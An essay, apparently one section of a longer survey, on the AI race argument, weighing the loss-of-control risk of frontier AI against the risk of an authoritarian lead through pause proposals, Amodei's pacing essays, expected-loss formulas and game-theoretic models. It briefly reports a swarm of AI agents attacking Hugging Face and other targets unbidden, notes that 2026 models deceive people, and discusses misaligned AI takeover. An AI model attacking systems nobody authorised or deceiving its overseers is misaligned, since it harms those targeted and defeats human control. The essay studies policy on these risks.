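# Slowing frontier AI: the danger of AGI weighed against the risk of an authoritarian lead

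## The argument and where it came from

The race argument in AI policy is the claim that a country should not slow its development of artificial intelligence, because a worse rival would then lead. The country is nearly always the United States and the rival China. Many of the people who make the argument also believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They fear that people may lose control of the technology if the leading companies build it too fast, but that an authoritarian government may build it first if those companies slow down.

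*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A severe alignment failure could lead to *loss of control*, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

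A *pause* temporarily halts the development of more capable models. *Pacing* means that developers keep building more capable models, but below full speed, so that safety work can keep up. A slowdown is *unilateral* when one country or bloc slows alone and *mutual* when rivals slow together under an agreement. A country's *lead* is how far ahead its models are in capability, usually measured in months. *Compute* is the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. The United States tries to limit China's access to compute through *export controls*, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. *Distillation* means training a model on another model's outputs, which cheaply copies part of its ability and helps those who are behind keep up.

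### Five premises

The race argument usually appears in compressed form. Written out, it needs five premises, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. Powerful AI is coming soon. Forecasts bear on this, and so do measurements of how fast models improve.
2. Whoever leads in AI gains large and lasting power. This is a matter for military and economic analysis, and for the record of how quickly rivals copy an advance.
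3. An authoritarian leader would be much worse than a democratic one. The evidence is how governments already use AI for surveillance and war, how carefully each side's developers work, and who would control the technology in a democracy.
4. Slowing down would hand over the lead. To test this one needs the size of the gap, in models and in chips, and an estimate of how much of it a given slowdown would use up.
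5. No agreement can prevent that. Game theory, the diplomatic record and the history of arms treaties all bear on this, as does the technical problem of *verification*, checking that the parties to an agreement keep it.

Someone could accept all five premises and still favour slowing down, because they imply only that a slowdown would raise the chance of an authoritarian lead. Whether to accept that risk depends on how dangerous it would be to carry on at full speed.

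Dario Amodei (2025), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in an article he co-wrote for The Wall Street Journal that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering by 2027. *AI as Normal Technology* instead forecasts that transformative economic and social effects will take decades, because people need far longer to build applications and adopt them than to invent new methods. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year before (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That supports the short timeline for capability but doesn't settle how long adoption will take, which matters because a country draws most of its economic and military power from technology in use.

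The claim about power is vaguer than its confident tone suggests. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked what a country is supposed to lead in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China runs AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. In his view, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could attack American infrastructure with tools that American systems could neither detect nor counter. The lead must also last beyond the next model release. These conditions are hard to meet, and a ranking of models cannot show whether any country meets them.

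### The pause letter and the replies to it

The argument became common in public debate in the spring of 2023, as a reply to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter signed by more than 31,000 people. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors", and governments were asked to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Other AI research could continue.

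About two weeks later Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave what became the standard answer. He opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. In the same interview he also said that concerns about AI might be understated, and that companies could end up in a race to the bottom, releasing systems they did not understand. He wanted the industry to agree on guardrails while it kept building.

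In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute argued that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing systems that may be uncontrollable. But the institute also conceded that the governance it hoped for would take longer than six months to develop, and a pause of that length would need a different defence. The claim that nobody wins persuades only people who already think loss of control is likely.

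Schmidt had also changed the proposal. The letter asked every key actor to stop, and he described what happens if only some do. People still made this mistake often enough in 2026 for the Astral Codex Ten Podcast to satirize it in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, where a supporter proposes a bilateral, mutually enforceable agreement with China and the opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally. The reply does reflect a serious concern, because if nothing can bind China, a mutual pause becomes unilateral as soon as China breaks it. The case for a mutual pause therefore depends on whether an agreement could hold.

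No pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had not halted their work because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Even people who feared AI disagreed about the remedy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander described a debate in which they could not settle what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible, or whether it would make matters better or worse. They came closest to agreeing that a successful pause would involve participating governments banning models above some level of training compute and leaving smaller ones alone.

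### Andreessen and Aschenbrenner

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen saw no dilemma. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he denied that AI could want to kill anyone, arguing that it is a machine without goals. "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance", he wrote (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He argued that China's leaders see AI as a means of controlling their population and intend to spread that model around the world, so the West should develop AI with maximum force and speed. According to Fortune (2023), he accepted that AI makes crime easier but expected people to use it for defence as well. His conclusion follows easily if loss of control is ruled out, but for anyone who thinks that danger is real, his argument omits one of the two risks being compared.

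"The Free World Must Prevail", part of an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, is the fullest early statement of the race argument by someone who took the danger of superintelligence seriously. Aschenbrenner drew an analogy with the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. If automated researchers compress decades of military invention into a few years, he reasoned, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, perhaps even against a nuclear power. He expected China to become competitive by building power plants and data centres faster and by stealing American methods. He thought a treaty would be too fragile to rely on, since either side could break out of it and would gain enormously by doing so.

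Yet Aschenbrenner did not want the leader to race at full speed to the end. He valued a large lead partly because the leader could give up some of it, for example by delaying six months at the critical stage to make sure a system was safe. A two-month lead would leave no such margin. The Future of Life Institute objected that a bid for "decisive military advantage" would itself be dangerous, because China or Russia might strike first to avoid permanent subjugation. This objection rests on his own estimate of the stakes but leads to the opposite policy. If superintelligence really confers that much power, rivals have strong reason to stop someone else from acquiring it.

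### Amodei's pacing essays

Amodei had long accepted most of the race argument. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, he called export controls "even more existentially important", a line that the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk quoted to him in an interview. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor. In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, said more bluntly that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and named compute as the most important ingredient.

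In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities, which was a notable change. His first reason was that AI was advancing drastically faster than before the summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors (*recursive self-improvement*). He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack.

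He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would have done with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show these behaviours, and researchers can learn from them. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is about when extra time is most useful, and it could be right even if the 2023 letter was right about the danger.

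His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
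- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei put a condition on the second step. He wrote that pacing among democracies is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", and that slowing by more than that would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. In the reasons Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and if they came through safely they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard sees a contradiction because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control and then treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei considers both the case in which China loses control and the case in which it does not. But he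 does not explain in that passage how a lead in models becomes a lead in drones, which someone still has to manufacture and supply in large numbers.

The condition also makes the goal harder to reach. According to WPXI, Amodei said in November that American models were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants an extra year or two. Democracies that slowed within such a lead could not gain that much time, and would have no lead left at the end, unless China also slowed or fell further behind for some other reason. Much of the plan therefore depends on widening the lead. The Indian Express reported that he backs tighter export controls and action against chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and that he thinks a wider lead over three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits. He would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on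 AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps later seek a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how wide a gap would be enough and got no clear answer. She concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". This is a weakness in the condition as it stands, because without a figure, any lead can look too small to justify slowing down.

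In November, Amodei (2026) kept the same balance in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build it first. But he now asked for legislation based on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposals. Frontier companies would have to assess risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and again at release. They would also have to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control, and regulators could block a model that failed. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, as banks admit supervisors.

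The other two principles deal with speed. A company that had built a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further frontier models, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the wait. Regulators would also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but proposed no figures for the thresholds. Anthropic meanwhile postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, endorsed several of these ideas but judged Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", because he doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe.

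### Four positions

Disagreement over all this has settled into roughly four camps, and most of what divides them is which premise they give up.

Some would keep developing AI at full speed, including Andreessen and President Donald Trump, who answered Amodei's call with "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Schmidt held a similar position in 2023, though he also wanted guardrails. People who hold this view can accept that AI is dangerous, but they must believe that slowing down would put America in more danger.

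Amodei would slow AI development only as far as the US lead allows. He accepts nearly all of the race argument but denies that every slowdown forfeits first place. Aschenbrenner took the same view of a six-month delay. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) sees more room to slow down because he measures the lead in compute. He argues that the real US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which a few months of slower research would not erase.

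Others would slow alone if necessary. Among recent pieces, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* comes closest to this position. It argues that the United States could regulate without an agreement because Chinese laboratories depend on following American ones and would also slow somewhat. This is a cautious version of the argument, since the United States would probably keep its lead. A bolder version would accept losing the lead, because a country gains nothing by being first to build something it cannot control. The Future of Life Institute's remark that nobody wins such a race supports that reasoning, although the institute itself called for everyone to pause.

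The last camp wants a treaty to stop frontier AI development. The institute moved in this direction in 2025, when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The campaign group PauseAI answers "Maybe" to the objection that China would never agree, and adds that people should still try. Amodei thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify. He is closer to the treaty's supporters on the danger of AI than on whether a pause is practical.

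## Comparing the two risks: decision analysis and philosophical argument

Most people in this dispute accept that both dangers are real but disagree about how large each one is. Decision analysts compare policies by *expected loss*. For each policy, they multiply the badness of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results, then prefer the policy with the lower total.

### The expected-loss formula

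Count a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control, as a loss of 1, and a democratic lead without a catastrophe as 0. The expected loss of a policy is then:

loss = (1 − r)m + r[c + (1 − c)a]

- *r* is the chance that the rival leads.
- *m* is the chance of catastrophe if the democracies lead.
- *c* is the chance of catastrophe if the rival leads.
- *a* is the badness, between 0 and 1, of a rival-led world that avoids catastrophe.

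Suppose m = 0.10 and r = 0.05 if the democracies race. Slowing down makes their own AI safer, so m falls to 0.06, but it raises r to 0.15. Let c = 0.10 and a = 0.3 in both cases. The expected loss is then 0.1135 for racing and 0.1065 for slowing. Slowing is slightly better here, but racing would be better if slowing raised r above about 0.17. Racing is also better if a = 0.6, when the expected loss is 0.127 for racing and 0.147 for slowing.

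All these inputs are invented, and nobody has reliable values for them, but the example can show which ones decide the result. Each table row after the first changes one thing about the original example.

| Assumption | Loss from racing | Loss from slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1135 | 0.1065 |
| A rival-led world is worse (a = 0.6) | 0.127 | 0.147 |
| The rival is more reckless (c = 0.30) | 0.1205 | 0.1275 |
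| Slowing buys half as much safety (m = 0.08) | 0.1135 | 0.1235 |
| AI is five times as dangerous for everyone (m = 0.50 or 0.30, c = 0.50) | 0.5075 | 0.3525 |

With the other inputs unchanged, slowing remains better only if a is below about 0.38, c is below 0.20, and slowing cuts m by about a third. The danger of AI therefore counts on both sides of the argument, since a high m favors slowing down while a high c is a reason not to let the rival lead.

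In the last row, slowing would be better even with a = 1, which treats a rival-led world as no better than extinction. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near one half therefore hardly needs to decide how bad a Chinese lead would be. For someone who puts it at 2%, and thinks slowing would cut it in the same proportion, racing is better unless a is below about 0.07. The game-theoretic model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a similar threshold. In that model, a moratorium can be in a state's own interest once the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected gain from supremacy.

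### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They define a government as racing if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. They identify four assumptions behind this policy. Three resemble the first three premises of the race argument, but the prize is larger. It is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The fourth is that some other country is already racing or probably will race.

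They also give three other reasons for racing. Well-designed AGI would bring large benefits, and it is better to have them sooner. Alignment researchers may need advanced models to study and to help with their work. And if AI speeds up its own development, AGI and the advantage it confers may be close.

At first they grant all four assumptions and argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Solving alignment would deal with only one of the five catastrophes they describe, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. People could still use obedient AGI to seize power, or start a war to stop a rival from getting it. A rapid series of disruptions could cause society to break down, or competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions until they lost control. Protecting against these dangers partly requires laws, treaties and public debate, which take time, and a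 race encourages secrecy.

Racing also hinders safety research. Much of this research consists of tests that show when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release, which are of little use to a developer who would lose too much by stopping. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with models at each level of capability. This is a good answer to the claim that alignment research needs advanced models, because researchers also need time with those models. It isn't conclusive, since better AI could get more safety work done each month, but a company in a close race would be tempted to use that AI to improve its next model instead.

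They then question whether a lead in AI would bring a decisive advantage. That might require being many steps ahead, and a country one step ahead may never get that far. Rivals can steal models, and most observers place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale whose top level would keep out the best-resourced states. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb data centres. Very fast AI self-improvement might open a large gap, but would also make it more likely that no government controlled the result.

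Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that this is never certain, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do the same. In 2025 they saw little sign of an all-out race, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and developers were still publishing many of their best models. Supporters of the race argument can fairly object that this leaves out the case they worry about most. American restraint could keep r in the formula low by leading China to slow down too, or China could use the time to catch up. The paper gives reasons to expect some restraint in return but no estimate of how much.

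As alternatives, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend agreements with inspections and penalties. They are unsure about deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Eric Schmidt, who opposed the 2023 pause, co-wrote the best-known deterrence proposal. Deterrence might gain time, but if data centres became too well protected to sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left.

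The paper's argument is stronger against racing at full speed than against keeping a lead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would both give up part of the lead for safety, so neither clearly fits its definition of racing. The paper also leaves out people who want to stay ahead but do not expect AI to give one country dominance. They could accept most of the paper and still oppose a slowdown that used up the whole lead.

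### Defeat, war and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) groups the dangers differently: the United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. The risk of losing (r) is easy to overlook. Racing lowers it but does not eliminate it, and a country that provokes its rival into a serious race may raise it again.

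In their account of war, military AI would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and might tempt weaker nuclear powers to automate a launch. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. The dispute over Taiwan increases these risks, because China claims the island and it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

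Rendall and colleagues don't consider such a war likely. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over a computing project that looks harmless. The same complacency could lead them to neglect the risk of losing control of AI. The formula has no separate term for war, so a catastrophic war has to be counted in m and c. If racing makes war more likely, the example above understates the danger of racing.

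The best reply is Aschenbrenner's point that a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models without proper checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. On this view, a larger lead lowers m as well as r.

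Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either persuade China to accept its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration. This last point is the most damaging, because a lead improves safety only if the leader gives up part of it, and so far nothing obliges the leader to do so. Their objections are weaker against a lead gained through export controls, which slow the rival without speeding up the leader, although Beijing might still see them as a bid for dominance.

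One of their proposals, sharing alignment research, would reduce the danger whichever country leads. No country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Shared methods should lower both m and c, and a lower c makes a slowdown less risky. But spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk to everyone. Binder (2021) argues in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should rationally accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity.

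### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of a race to suppose that the United States wins by building AGI a year or two before China. In this scenario, China's leaders see that AGI is possible and start a crash programme to copy it. Gwern asks what the United States would do while China tries to catch up.

Gwern considers what a government could do if it reached AGI before China. It could sabotage Chinese projects by hacking them, seek international approval for air strikes, or share the technology to buy China off. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until Chinese AGI arrives. He asks supporters of racing which option they would choose and why a government would really carry it out. Asking the AGI for a plan would not help if the only workable plans were ones the government had already refused to carry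 out. He draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which continued after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival programme. The United States got the bomb, and the Soviet Union then wanted one too.

Leavy, who called slowing down self-sabotage, says a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the freely available models on which everyone else builds. Owning those models gives a country influence it can use without defeating anyone. But he thinks China is already ahead there, since users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months.

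A more direct answer is to negotiate from the lead, as Amodei proposes. Aschenbrenner would use the lead to set up an international safety regime. That is a real plan, but China must sign before it catches up, and it will do so only if the terms look better than waiting. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" over the rules and values of a world with advanced AI. In such a contest, the leader has to keep setting standards, supplying other countries and defending itself, rather than make a single final move.

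This makes the case for leading more believable but also less urgent. If an American lead would be temporary, a Chinese lead probably would be too, which would make a smaller than talk of world domination suggests. If a lead would be decisive, losing the race would be a disaster, but the winner would have to be willing to use its lead against a nuclear power, and the rival would have a strong reason to strike first. A country could still do lasting damage with a lead that wasn't decisive, as in Bauschard's example of an attack on infrastructure. Supporters of the race argument need to say which kind of lead they mean, because they can't assume that a lead would be both as important as a decisive one and as safe as a temporary one.

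### How much worse a Chinese lead would be

Amodei fears a Chinese lead. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", he wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic explains that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish other people, and that powerful AI could remove that need. China already uses AI for surveillance, so the fear is reasonable. But the formula measures the difference a Chinese *lead* would make, and much of this harm does not depend on one. The Chinese government could automate repression at home with models a year behind the best American ones, whether American developers slowed down or raced.

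A lead would add to China's power over people in other countries. China could sell better tools of repression to other governments, gain military advantages and have more influence over how other countries use AI. These harms are serious, but for most of the world they fall well short of conquest unless the lead is decisive.

The formula also favours the democracies by assigning their lead a loss of zero. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Amodei himself ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control data centres and models and may influence many millions of users. To allow for this, let *d* be the badness of a democratic lead that avoids catastrophe but ends in some abuse of power. The first part of the formula becomes (1 − r)[m + (1 − m)d]. In the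 version of the example where a = 0.6, racing stops being better once d exceeds about 0.36. The democracies would have to abuse their power quite badly to change the comparison, so this is a reason to lower one's estimate of the gap, but not to zero.

How careful China would be is also disputed. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, which suggests a higher c. But a party determined to keep power has reason to fear a system it cannot control. That fear might lead it to stop a dangerous project, though officials might hide bad news from their superiors. So c could be higher or lower than m, and the example sets it equal to the racing value of m only for simplicity.

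### Losses that cannot be undone

Extinction is permanent, and a loss of human control over AI could be too. Past dictatorships have ended because rulers died, elites split or soldiers refused to fire. A dictatorship with AI police and soldiers would depend less on human loyalty and might last indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues consider this a reasonable fear, even though they oppose racing.

One can account for the possibility that a rival's lead becomes permanent by splitting *a* into two cases. If a permanent dictatorship has a badness of 0.9, a temporary rival lead has a badness of 0.1, and *q* is the chance that a rival lead becomes permanent, then *a* = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). With these figures, which are also invented, racing becomes the better choice in the original example once *q* passes about 0.35. Much of the disagreement over *a* may be about *q*, since some people imagine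 a bad government that lasts a few decades and others imagine one that never ends.

How bad permanent dictatorship is compared with extinction is partly a question of values. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who think this way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. People under a dictatorship would still be alive, some of their lives would be worth living, and their descendants might find a way out, however unlikely that is, so *a* should normally be below 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and suggest that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, which would make the case against racing stronger than their own payoff figures suggest. The danger of permanence is also not limited to a Chinese lead, since they note that a reckless race could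 fix bad values in place permanently even if everyone survived.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) worries that a short moratorium could also become permanent, and that the system needed to enforce a global one could itself become totalitarian. This is less of a problem when one company slows down alone, since its pause ends when a competitor catches up.

### The cost of waiting

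Bostrom's main concern is what people would lose while waiting for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old. In this model, building it immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years. Bostrom adds several complications to the model before he draws any practical lesson.

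The more useful models ask how long to wait. Delay costs lives but gives safety researchers time. In Bostrom's basic version some delay is worthwhile if

p(h + s) > h − k

Here *p* is the present chance of catastrophe, *h* the yearly death rate now, *k* the yearly death rate after success and *s* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces *p*. With his death rates and a 10% chance of catastrophe, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work cuts that chance by about 20% a year.

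This threshold is probably too high for short delays. The model assumes a constant death rate of about 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the required improvement falls to about 6% a year. In the earlier example, slowing cut the danger by 40%. If that took three years, the improvement would be about 16% a year, which is below Bostrom's threshold but well above the corrected one.

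The harm from delay is still large enough to matter in a close case. If only people now alive count, and a catastrophe would kill them all, a year's delay for everyone causes a loss of up to about 0.0075 on the formula's scale. That would cancel the 0.007 advantage slowing had in the original example. The actual loss would be smaller, since new treatments need trials and take years to reach most patients.

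In most of Bostrom's models, the best delay is modest, often months or a few years. He expects safety work to progress fastest just after AGI-ready systems exist, when researchers can test them directly. He therefore advises developers to move quickly towards AGI and be ready to pause before they deploy it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan to save a lead for the critical stage than to an early pause. It requires developers to recognise that stage when they reach it and to have some lead left.

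Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, rejects Bostrom's analysis as reckless. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, so he gives no weight to the loss of future generations if humanity goes extinct. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying soon in return for a thousand-year life. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to such criticism that he was examining one component of a more complicated ethics and would not defend his restricted viewpoint as the correct one. The choice of viewpoint greatly affects the conclusion, since Bostrom's earlier work showed that if future generations count equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

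The harm from delay also depends on which countries slow down. If the United States slowed alone, new cures would still arrive from China, perhaps only a little later, provided China shared them. If both countries slowed, patients everywhere would have to wait, but neither country would fall behind. Opponents of a slowdown therefore cannot count the full harm of a lost lead and the full harm of delayed cures against the same proposal.

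## Game theory: when rivals race and when they hold back

The expected-loss formula takes the chance that a rival leads as given. That chance depends on how hard the rival pushes, which depends partly on what the rival expects the other side to do. Game theorists study choices like these by looking for *equilibria*, combinations of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own, and which can be hard to leave even when they are bad for everyone.

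At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult when both men say they want it.

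### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the *prisoner's dilemma* in 1950. In its familiar form, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. If AI development follows the same pattern, each country prefers to build AGI whether or not its rival does, although both would rather that neither did. Under any agreement to stop, each side would then have a reason to cheat from the first day.

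*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race between two states. A state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down to work on safety becomes less secure if the other keeps going. Both therefore cut safety to the minimum. This result depends on leaving the risk of a disaster from misaligned AI out of the security formula, which the paper justifies on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger and misalignment a later one. Governments may well think this way, but if so, the dilemma comes from their priorities, which they could change.

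A LessWrong post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, includes the risk of losing control of AI in the payoffs. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing −1, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*, which lowers both sides' payoffs by 9. If neither builds, both get 0. If *q* is 2%, the average payoffs are as follows, with this country's first in each pair.

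| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 0, 0 | −1.16, 0.80 |
| This country builds | 0.80, −1.16 | −0.18, −0.18 |

Building is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries build and get −0.18, although they would each get 0 if neither built. The payoffs change when *q* is 20%.

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
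| This country builds | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

A country now does best to pause if its rival pauses, because the risks of building alone outweigh the benefits. If the rival builds, the country still does better to build. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both countries pause and one in which both build. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone.

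The game changes type when building alone has an expected value of zero. This happens when the chance of disaster, *q*, equals W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of the disaster. With W = 1 and D = 9, the crossover is 10%. It would be 50% if the disaster were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it were 99 times as bad. The post uses this to answer Hunter Ash, who had argued that a country can hold nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act. He concluded that nothing can deter a builder unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". But deterrence doesn't require retaliation if building alone already does the builder more harm than good.

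The crossover formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, so fear of Chinese rule cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does raise the amount of trust that a mutual pause needs. In the 20% table, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 44% likely to pause. If losing were five times as bad, the threshold would be about 71%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accordingly calls the race a "trust dilemma".

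A successful pause could also undermine itself. If safety research brought *q* down from 20% to 9%, building alone would be worth 0.10 again, and each side would have a reason to break out. Each side would still lose 0.81 on average if both raced then. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout therefore has some force even in a stag hunt, because the temptation to cheat returns before AI is safe.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show what else decides which game two countries are in. In their model one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one. They face a prisoner's dilemma if

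(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Here *x* is the chance that the slower country still gets there first, A − B is how much more a country gains by arriving first rather than second, and *c* is the harm to both if either accelerates. If the gap in gains is 10 and the slower country has a 30% chance, both race unless the harm exceeds 2. If that chance rises to 45%, a harm of 0.5 is enough to make cooperation possible. A large prize therefore leads to a race only if speed also makes a real difference to who wins.

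In many games, players who meet repeatedly can cooperate because each can punish the other later. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI weakens this threat, since its arrival ends the game. In their model, cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. So restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, unless the perceived danger rises too. They also find that a country always wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. This follows from their acknowledged assumption that two racing countries create no more danger than one.

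### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (published in a journal in 2016), presented the first formal model of an AI race. The model assumes that teams are racing and lets them choose how much safety to give up.

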